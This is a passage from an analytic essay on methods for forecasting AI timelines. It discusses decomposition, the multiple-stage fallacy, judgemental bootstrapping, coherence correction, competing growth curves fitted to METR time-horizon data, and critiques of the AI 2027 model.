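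*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of judged probability based on effects like this one. People judge a death from "natural causes" more likely when it is described as "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes". Splitting the alternative into cases in the same way makes the event seem less likely. Participants might have taken the longer description as a hint, so another test left the choice of case to chance. Each participant took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

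A forecaster can push a probability up or down without any new evidence by choosing how to break the forecast into parts. Someone who lists five routes to full coding automation will think it more likely than someone who lists five obstacles. The obvious precaution is to make both lists and see how far apart the resulting probabilities are.

### Long chains of "and"

Some forecasts multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen for an outcome to occur. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance of winning it, which he went on to do. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043 and got 0.4%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy and argue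 that such estimates are reliably too low.

People often forget that a later step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of six milestones has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each milestone then has a 60% chance on its own. Multiplying six of those gives 4.7%, but the correct chance of reaching all six is 27%, almost all of it from the fast case. A careful forecaster would give 60% to the first milestone, 75% to the second if the first is reached, and 90% to the sixth if the first five are reached, because five successes are strong evidence that progress is fast.

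People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, and lowering each step's probability slightly can lower the final forecast a lot. Ten steps at 95% each have a 60% chance of all succeeding. At 85% each, the chance is 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for the chance of each step given the earlier ones, but their forecast is just as sensitive to the estimates for each step. Their ten steps average 58%, and an average of 75% would have given a forecast of 5.6%, 14 times as high as theirs.

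A chain also describes only one route to the event. If the event can happen in other ways, the product is the probability of that route alone, and the forecaster has to add the probability of the others.

Defenders of the method reply that multiplication doesn't cause the errors. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If every number is right, the product is right, however long the chain. Some events need many things to go well, and a direct guess can miss that too, because a detailed and plausible story tends to feel more likely than it is. One surprising election also doesn't show that a 2% forecast was wrong. The almanac experiments can't settle the matter, since they multiplied quantities rather than the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

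A very low probability calculated by multiplying the probabilities of many steps deserves suspicion, and a forecaster can test it fairly quickly. They can start from the last step, assume every earlier step has happened, and ask what could still go wrong. If little could, the last step's probability should be well above 90%. They can then add up the probabilities of the ways the event could fail and check whether the total matches the chance of failure implied by the original calculation.

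Most timelines models avoid such chains because they calculate a date from measured trends, but the problem returns when a forecaster adds requirements. Suppose full automation needs five separate abilities, and each has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If they were independent, the chance of having all five by then would be about 3%. But all five depend on the same training methods and chips, so the true figure could be many times higher.

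### Tests with language models

Recent tests have used language models, which can answer hundreds of questions about future events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025, on subjects such as court cases and economic data. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then received the results and made the final forecast.

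They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.141 to 0.132 with sub-questions, and the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. But that version also included additional research done two days later, so the extra information may explain some or all of the gain.

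The sub-questions improved one part of the score and slightly worsened another. Calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequency of events, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The model's score for distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, where higher is better, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The model used its judgement to combine the sub-forecasts instead of an equation, so the experiment tested splitting a question up, not calculating an answer from the parts.

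On factual questions, how much splitting helps depends on what the model already knows. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports substantial gains from sub-questions on problems that require combining two facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports the method's main limitation, which is that it doesn't make up for facts the model lacks. This fits the human evidence, where splitting helped people use knowledge they had but did little for those who didn't know the parts.

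Choosing the parts may be harder for a language model than estimating them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. It then generated many forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events, and extracted the actual disagreements. The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than they would have if someone had shuffled the entries between them. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ over free throws, but they differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The advance lists were a poor guide to what made the model's forecasts vary, but they may still have contained sensible parts, because a point on which forecasts differ need not decide the outcome.

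### From almanacs to AI timelines

An almanac question resembles a timelines forecast in that the person answering has scattered relevant knowledge but no direct memory of the answer. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result closer to real forecasting, Einhorn's 1972 finding that decomposition predicted survival times for patients with Hodgkin's disease better than overall judgements did. However, doctors had experience with many such patients, while nobody has seen a laboratory automate all its coding.

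Decomposition helped most with numbers in the millions, but timelines models also estimate a different kind of quantity, a wait in months or years, which people can picture. A forecaster whose 80% range for the wait runs from 2 to 20 years has a typical error of only 0.39 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2.5, if the range is well calibrated. To improve on that by multiplying three independent estimates, each would have to be accurate to within a factor of 1.7. Few of the judgemental inputs to a timelines model are that accurate. Biological Anchors even reverses the usual advantage of decomposition, since it derives an ordinary date from amounts of computation that run to dozens of digits.

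The toy model does better than this comparison suggests because it doesn't simply multiply its parts. In the earlier example, the 80% range for the ability needed spans a factor of 144, which corresponds to an error of 0.84. The logarithm in the equation compresses this to about 10 months either way on a wait of 22 months. Errors in the doubling time aren't reduced, since doubling that time doubles the wait, but METR at least measures it.

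Nearly all of this benefit depends on the assumption that time horizons keep growing exponentially. In an almanac question, the relationship between the parts is true by definition. For example, the number of film packs is the number of owners times the average number of packs per owner. A timelines model instead combines its parts according to a theory about AI progress, and if that theory is wrong, perfect estimates of the parts still give the wrong date. None of the almanac experiments tested how well people choose a structure when their choice could be wrong.

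A forecaster can test whether breaking a forecast into parts helps by trying it on questions that resolve soon, such as what the longest time horizon METR has measured will be six months from now. The forecaster would answer each question twice, once directly and once using the same parts as the longer-term forecast. A dozen such questions would give some evidence of whether the parts help over short periods, although a growth curve that works for six months may still fail over three years.

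## Making the judgements consistent

Even a forecaster who chooses good inputs is unlikely to combine them the same way twice. They may give one date on Monday and another on Friday although nothing has happened in between. An equation avoids this problem because it always gives the same date for the same inputs. Psychologists have measured how much accuracy people lose through this inconsistency, and found that a crude equation fitted to an expert's own judgements usually predicts a little better than the expert.

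### Replacing the expert with an equation

The technique is called judgemental bootstrapping, and is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also known as bootstrapping. A researcher collects an expert's judgements on many cases, along with the information the expert had about each one. The researcher then fits a linear equation (a weighted sum) that predicts the judgements from that information, and uses it in the expert's place. Armstrong (2001) explains in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the equation applies the expert's rules consistently. Because the equation only imitates the expert, the researcher can fit it without knowing how the cases turned out.

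Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, fitted an equation to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a firm diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could measure accuracy as the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical equation 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still were.

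A formula shows where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy, r, into two terms:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear equation, G is how closely the judge's equation agrees with that one, and Rₛ is how closely the judge sticks to their own equation. The second term is any valid skill that a weighted sum can't express, and C measures its strength. Replacing the judge with their equation raises Rₛ to 1 and removes the second term, which leaves an accuracy of G × Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, the first term was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second was just under 0.05. Perfect consistency raised the first term to 0.31, but losing the second cancelled more than half of that gain.

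A low Rₛ can mean that a judge is erratic, or that the judge faithfully follows a rule too complicated for a simple equation to capture. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient helps distinguish the two, because it cancels random errors but keeps any rule they share. The average scored 0.35 and an equation fitted to it scored 0.33, so bootstrapping added nothing once averaging had removed most of the random error.

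### How much the expert's weights matter

If consistency explains the gain, an equation with the wrong weights might do just as well. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 by giving each piece of information a random weight, keeping only its direction, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They made 10,000 such equations for each of five data sets. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the correlations:

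| What people predicted | Judges | Judges' equations | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
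| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better every time. The judges' opinions about how much each variable mattered therefore added nothing here. The judges contributed by knowing which variables to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction takes little more than choosing the right variables and adding them up.

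Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for their equations. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the equations beat their loan officers, up from a minority. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their equations.

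*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) argued that the method improves judgements "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions, and later reviews broadly agree. A working-paper version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 tasks from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their equations. The equations' advantage was larger where outcomes were more predictable and judges were less experienced or less consistent. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

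The gain may be much smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, and found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the gain for experts was too small to distinguish from zero. However, they did not regard the difference between the two groups as clear evidence that expertise matters. They count 42 tasks on which the equation did better, but their results list 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses. Four of the ties came from weather forecasting.

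### One event and no outcomes

The equation in a timelines model normally comes from a theory of AI progress, rather than from fitting the modeller's own past judgements. The model still has the advantage of consistency, but most of the evidence above doesn't apply to it.

Goldberg had hundreds of patients, but full coding automation will happen only once. A forecaster could instead invent thirty combinations of present horizon, doubling time and required horizon, write down a date for each, and fit an equation to the answers. This would show whether the forecaster reacts too weakly to a change in the doubling time, for example, but not whether the dates are accurate. Researchers trust bootstrapping where outcomes are missing because it worked where they had outcomes, mostly on short-term predictions about patients, students and firms. On such tasks, judges usually know at least whether each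 item should raise or lower the prediction. If G is negative because the judge has the main relationship backwards, perfect consistency makes the predictions worse.

Correlation also measures how well a judge orders cases, so a judge who places every event exactly ten years too late still scores a perfect 1. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most practical choices are comparisons, such as which students to admit. A timelines forecast, however, has to get the date itself right, so the exact values of its inputs matter a great deal.

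The formula does help in deciding whether an author should adjust the model's result by judgement, as the AI Futures Project does. An adjustment brings back some of the inconsistency that the equation removed, but it also adds any knowledge the author has that the equation can't express. For Goldberg's psychologists, the inconsistency reduced accuracy slightly more than the extra knowledge improved it. Nobody can yet calculate which effect is larger for AI forecasters. But averaging several people's adjustments should reduce the inconsistency and keep the knowledge they share. In Goldberg's data, averaging the judges improved accuracy more than replacing a typical judge with an equation.

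### The nearest consistent set

A forecaster can also be inconsistent within a single set of answers. Suppose someone gives full coding automation a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, a 40% chance of arriving from 2029 to 2032, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. These add up to 120%. Coherence correction replaces them with the nearest set of probabilities that obeys the rules, where "nearest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes. In this case it takes a third of the excess from each number:

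- before 2029: 50% − 6.7% = 43.3%
- 2029 to 2032: 40% − 6.7% = 33.3%
- later or never: 30% − 6.7% = 23.3%

The correction improves the forecast whatever happens. The table shows this with the Brier score, summed over the three periods (lower is better).

| When automation arrives | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| Later or never | 0.900 | 0.887 |

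The gain is 0.013 in every row. Geometrically, the sets of three numbers that add up to 100% form a flat surface, and the truth lies on it. Moving a point off the surface to the nearest point on it brings it closer to every point on the surface, including the truth. The improvement is guaranteed because it requires no knowledge of AI, and for the same reason the forecaster can't learn from it which date is more likely.

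The correction also doesn't identify which number was wrong. If the forecaster added the "later or never" category as an afterthought, its number probably needs the biggest change, and rethinking it would be better than trimming all three equally. The result also depends on the measure of distance, as Pettigrew (2017) discusses in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*. For answers of 65%, 50% and 3%, minimising the squared change gives 57.5%, 42.5% and 0%, so an outcome the forecaster thought unlikely becomes impossible. Dividing each answer by the total gives about 55%, 42% and 2.5%, which seems much more sensible.

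Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, extended the idea to panels of experts. Their method allows experts to give inconsistent answers and to skip events they know nothing about, whereas plain averaging needs every expert to answer every question consistently. They prove some guarantees about its performance and report that its forecasting gains on real data were competitive with those of rival methods.

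In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested correction on the judgements of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a detained person who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, then estimated the chance that the person came from each one. Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

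Half the analysts had just trained in a standard intelligence technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they fill in a grid showing how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, against 154% for the untrained half. They were also slightly less accurate, though both differences could be due to chance. Setting out the evidence in a grid evidently doesn't make the conclusions consistent if people still combine it intuitively. When the analysts only had to divide 100% between "friendly" and "hostile", both groups came close to the correct total.

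Correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9. Mandel and colleagues also ran the correction on random numbers, which reduced the error of those numbers from 33 points to 21. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error after correction. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing an excess that had little to do with the evidence. The analysts did know something, because averaging more of their answers steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

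### Sixty-nine years between two questions

AI researchers have given inconsistent forecasts of their own field. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them and asked each one of two questions, chosen at random. The median forecast was 2047 among those asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 among those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation.

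An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, and it could be earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the groups were random and large enough that chance can't plausibly explain a 69-year gap.

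To build a model, respondents would have to say where the 69 years come from. The need to combine many tasks in a job doesn't explain the gap, because deciding what to do next is also a task, so the 2047 estimate should already include it. It should also include physical work, since "every task" covers plumbing. Employers and regulators may be slow to accept machines, but that falls outside both questions, which were about feasibility rather than adoption.

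A legitimate difference could remain if respondents took "task" to mean something short and self-contained, like the tasks in METR's tests. In the toy model, going from one-hour tasks to a 40-year career of 80,000 working hours takes 16.3 doublings, which would explain a gap of about 5 years at 3.6 months per doubling or 9.5 years at 7 months. A gap of 69 years would need 118 doublings even at the slower pace. It would make sense only if progress nearly stopped after machines mastered the short tasks, or if jobs required something the time horizon doesn't measure. Both are possible, but probably few respondents had either in mind.

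Coherence correction would only average the two answers. If one group gave "every task" a 50% chance by some year and the other gave "every occupation" 25%, the nearest consistent answer would be 37.5% for both, which would be right only by luck. "Every task" may be so abstract that people forget the hard cases, which would make the later date more trustworthy. Or "occupation" may bring surgeons and novelists to mind and make the obstacles seem bigger than they are. A model doesn't settle which is true, but it narrows the disagreement from dates to what a job requires beyond its tasks.

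### Consistent and wrong

In the three-number example, consistency affects the score much less than knowledge does. If automation arrives before 2029, the forecaster whose numbers added up to 120% scores 0.500, and correcting them improves the score only to 0.487. A forecaster who gave the three periods 10%, 20% and 70% would be perfectly consistent but would score much worse, at 1.34.

Among people, consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) gave more weight to forecasters whose answers were consistent with each other, and this improved the combined answers to general-knowledge questions. When Mandel and colleagues tried this weighting on the intelligence analysts, it did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

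Consistency doesn't help identify which forecasting models are accurate, because any model without coding mistakes produces consistent probabilities. The toy model forecasts October 2028 if the doubling time is 3.6 months and July 2030 if it is 7 months, and both forecasts follow the rules of probability.

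## Choosing the equations

The toy model assumes that the doubling time stays constant, whether it is 3.6 months or 7. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 6.2 doublings from 27 hours to one working year would take 17 months instead of 22. If each took 10% longer, they would take 29 months. A forecaster who varies only the three listed inputs won't see the one-year difference between these two results.

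The gap widens with the number of doublings still to come. In spring 2025, forecasters who thought full coding automation required a horizon of ten working years had about 16 doublings left to forecast, and their choice of curve type affected the result more than almost any other choice they made.

### Two curves through the same points

In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, fitted two curves to METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon. The first is the type that AI 2027 used, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last:

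H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the horizon at the start, in spring 2025. T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The best fit was H₀ = 9.5 minutes, T₀ = 0.3855 years and α = 8.38%.

The second curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", is an exponential with a squared term in the exponent. The following form reproduces titotal's dates:

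H(t) = H₀ × 2^(At² + Bt)

Here H₀ is again 9.5 minutes, A is 0.1, B is 2.17 and t is in years. Both curves have three fitted numbers, and both grow faster than exponentially. The equations give these horizons:

| | Shrinking doubling times | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Spring 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Spring 2024 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Spring 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
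| Spring 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| Spring 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| Spring 2029 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| Start of 2030 | infinite | 960 hours |

The curves differ by no more than about 15% over the six years before spring 2025, well within measurement error, but four years later they differ by a factor of 8,000.

In the first equation, the bracket reaches zero after T₀/α years, here 4.6, and the horizon becomes infinite. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in AI 2027's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a Superhuman Coder was still mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how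 capable AI already is. That is a fair answer, but it means that changing one input at a time tests a curve that nobody considers realistic.

Quadexp, by contrast, never becomes infinite, whatever its parameters. Raising B by a fifth gives a horizon of about two working years at the start of 2030. A Monte Carlo simulation that varied the parameters of one equation thousands of times would not show what the other equation implies.

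On its time-horizon page, METR defends the plain exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the simplest hyperbola is the first equation with α set to 50%, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Its poor fit is weak evidence about an α of 8%. Still, *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued against giving a superexponential fit to these measurements much weight, such as more than 5%. A reply from the AI 2027 side mostly agreed about the data and said the case for such a curve was mainly conceptual.

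Modellers also choose how to measure fit. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, rather than in its logarithm. A 10% miss on a five-hour horizon is then an error of 30 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of a ten-second horizon is an error of only 90 seconds, so the newest models determine nearly the whole curve. The early models would matter much more on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage errors count equally.

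### From under a year to never

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why it might be right, and read off when they reached the horizons that two AI 2027 forecasters thought a Superhuman Coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic had chosen one and a half working months, and Lifland ten years.

| Curve | Argument for it | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times shrink by 20% | Only recent growth counts, and it is accelerating | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
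| AI 2027, Jurkovic's median settings | Doublings get easier, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | The recent speed-up is permanent | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been accelerating slowly all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | The speed-up may be noise | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a 10-hour ceiling | Most exponentials in technology eventually stop | never | never |

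titotal endorsed none of them and did not think them equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog. The two sides disagree about the weights. Lifland accepted that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found quadexp less plausible than his own if growth was going to be superexponential at all. He expects AI eventually to beat people at tasks of every length, which means an infinite horizon, and quadexp never gets there.

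This is a legitimate reason to prefer one equation to another, and other people can argue with it. But it concerns where the curve ends up, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. Lifland also tried to check the shape against his own experience of coding. Without looking at what his answers implied, he estimated how hard it is to go from one hour to four hours, one week to four weeks, and one year to four years. The first comparison between these estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, and the second implied 30%. No equation with a fixed percentage can match both. He tried other functions, found none that was both better and about as simple, and kept the old one.

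### Guessing the ceiling

A logistic curve grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If E is the exponential that it follows early on and K is the ceiling,

logistic value = E ÷ (1 + E/K)

When the exponential reaches half an hour, a curve with a ceiling of 10 hours is at 28.6 minutes, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is at 30.0 minutes. No time-horizon measurement is precise enough to tell them apart. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the curve with the lower ceiling is at 5 hours and the other is at 9.9. Forecasters can therefore estimate the ceiling from the data only once growth has slowed noticeably. METR makes the same point about its own data, where small differences would lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

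AI 2027 ran into this problem with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. One of its two forecasting methods needed the date when AI would score 1.5, which the forecasters took to be the level of the best human. When titotal fitted a logistic curve without fixing any of its parameters, the ceiling was barely above the scores AI had already reached, so the curve never reached 1.5. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted only the rest of the curve. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. titotal objected that they had tried only ceilings well above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

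The forecasters were right to reject the unrestricted fit. It put the ceiling near 0.5, but METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and some people had scored higher, so knowledge of the tasks was more reliable than the fitted curve. They also treated the ceiling as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25, which leaves about a 2% chance that it is below 1.5. But titotal's objection is also valid, because the test covered only the range in which the answer was stable. A reader who saw a curve drawn through data points could easily have thought that the data determined the date, when the date depended on a guess about the ceiling.

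The curve had little influence because the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had set by hand. The curve's 80% range for reaching 1.5 ran from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The AI Futures Project dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

### Distributions and the last one per cent

Modellers also choose the shape of each input's distribution. AI 2027 used lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail with no maximum. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses triangular ones, which rise in a straight line to a peak and then fall in a straight line to zero at a fixed maximum. Both shapes can match AI 2027's 80% range for the doubling time, which was 2.5 to 9 months. With that range, a lognormal distribution has a median of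 4.7 months and a 3% chance of exceeding a year, while a triangular one with its peak at 4.5 months has a median of 5.4 months and no chance of exceeding a year. For the toy model's 6.2 doublings, the difference in medians alone moves the date by four months.

METR's model also draws its inputs independently. Two inputs will both fall in their slowest tenth 1% of the time if they are independent, but about 3% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Very late dates usually require several slow inputs at once, so assuming independence may understate their probability.

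A more consequential choice is whether the equations allow full automation. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a default ceiling of 105%, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. METR calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". METR's own model has a ceiling of 100%, which AI approaches but never reaches, so METR instead forecasts when AI will automate 99% of research, with a median of 2032.

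The extra five points can move the date of full automation by years. Suppose automation follows a logistic curve on which 12 times as much effective compute raises it from about 50% to about 73%, a slope within METR's range. Lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% then multiplies the effective compute needed for full automation by 56. METR assumes that computation currently grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so this would add about a year and a half. If the ceiling is exactly 100%, the curve never reaches full automation. The date for 99% automation depends far less on the ceiling, so it is the better one to use for most purposes.

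### Checks and what they cost

A modeller can run several equations and state how much weight each one gets. AI 2027's forecasters gave about 45% each to exponential and superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. Stating the weights makes the choice visible, but they are guesses too. According to titotal, an update within two months raised the chance that growth would eventually be superexponential to about 90%. The median can also be very sensitive to the weights. titotal's two fitted curves reach a ten-year horizon in October 2028 and May 2031. If a forecast used only those two curves, moving the weight on the first past 50% would shift the median by about two and a half years. The equations' labels can also be misleading, because AI 2027's "exponential" option became superexponential once the simulation added AI's help with research.

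The AI Futures Model makes the shape of the curve a parameter, d, so an ordinary sensitivity test can measure its effect. Each doubling takes d times as much effort as the last, so growth is exponential if d is 1, faster than exponential if d is lower, and slower if d is higher. METR found that changing d alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That range doesn't account for curves outside this family, such as quadexp.

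Backcasting means running a model backwards from its starting date and comparing the result with what happened. titotal did this with AI 2027's model and found that, in the model, AI in 2022 multiplied the speed of AI research by about 0.6, which means it slowed research down. The forecasters believed that AI had sped research up by 3–30%. The error came from how the code filled in the values between today's speed-up of 1.1 and a Superhuman Coder's 8.5. The published code put the halfway point at 3.06, the geometric mean of the two. Lifland had meant to subtract 1, which represents no help, from each value, take the geometric mean of the resulting 0.1 and 7.5, and add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. The correction left the endpoints unchanged but moved the median date nine months later.

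With the mistake fixed, the superexponential version matched past time horizons much better and the exponential version matched the early ones worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good match was partly luck, since nobody had run the backcast before publication. The match is therefore slightly better evidence than one the model had been tuned to produce, but it is still weak, because both of titotal's fitted curves would pass the same test. Backcasting also can't check a process that has only just begun. METR considers it infeasible for its own model, which is mainly about the automation of AI research, because there was hardly any before 2025.

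Another check is to fit the curve to part of the data and test it on the rest. titotal counted only 11 points in METR's 2025 data, so holding back four would leave seven to fit three parameters. Publishing the curve and testing it on new data as they arrive usually makes more sense.

Because there is so little data, titotal would prefer fewer parameters than AI 2027's simpler method, which has at least nine by titotal's count. The AI Futures Project relies on its general argument for modelling, which is that forecasters have to weigh by intuition whatever the equations leave out. Each is right about the drawback of the other's approach. METR's simpler model is a useful compromise because it cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and still gives dates in the early 2030s for most settings. But it borrows much of the larger model's structure, so the agreement between the two shows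 that the extra 25 parameters matter less than one might fear, and doesn't independently confirm the date.

### What the 2026 measurements ruled out

The first new results after AI 2027 were hard to interpret. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter there took this as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project compared GPT-5 with the 15-minute model from which its forecast had started. It calculated a doubling time of seven months, the slow long-run pace, counting from that model's release in February, or four months counting from the forecast's publication in April. The second figure should have been 5.3 months, because the project counted 3.2 months between April and August instead of 4.2. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline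 updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at 135 days, about four and a half months.

Growth then sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year.

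Their highest figure, 27 hours, is for 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, and GPT-5's ratio was similar, so the comparable figure is about 5 hours. That rules out the two fastest of titotal's six curves, which reach 250 hours by mid-2026. METR's long-run trend was too low, giving only one to two hours for November 2026. A ceiling of 10 hours now looks unlikely too, because growth would already have fallen to half its original rate, but a ceiling of 1,000 hours still fits the data.

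The curve with shrinking doubling times, which becomes infinite in 2029, gives 5.2 hours for November 2026, and quadexp gives 2.3. The first curve's apparent success doesn't favor it over a plain exponential that starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every four and a half months, which also gives 5.2 hours but doesn't reach ten years until May 2031. The current pace doesn't distinguish them either, because METR's doubling time of 3.6 months falls between the 3.1 months that the accelerating curve implies for November and the exponential's 4.5. Even quadexp isn't clearly ruled out, since the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered possible could cut the measured horizon to about 2 hours. METR also had to switch to harder tasks to get the 27-hour figure, because its older ones were unreliable above 16 hours.

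All these comparisons use benchmark tasks. The original AI 2027 scenario does even worse against the companies' internal figures that Naam used, with predicted horizons 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. If the internal figures are the better guide to automation, the forecasters have been fitting their curves to the wrong quantity.

The remaining curves' predictions for the benchmark itself will soon diverge. For the end of 2027, the accelerating fit gives an 80% horizon of about 215 hours, the exponential fit 40 hours and the quadexp fit 17 hours. To distinguish the accelerating fit from the exponential, METR will need tasks that take a skilled person more than a month, and reliable estimates of how long people take to complete them.

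## Finding the inputs that decide the answer

The toy model has only three inputs, so anyone can check it by hand. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, and few readers have time to argue about every one. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, so readers can use it to find the guesses worth arguing about.

### One input at a time

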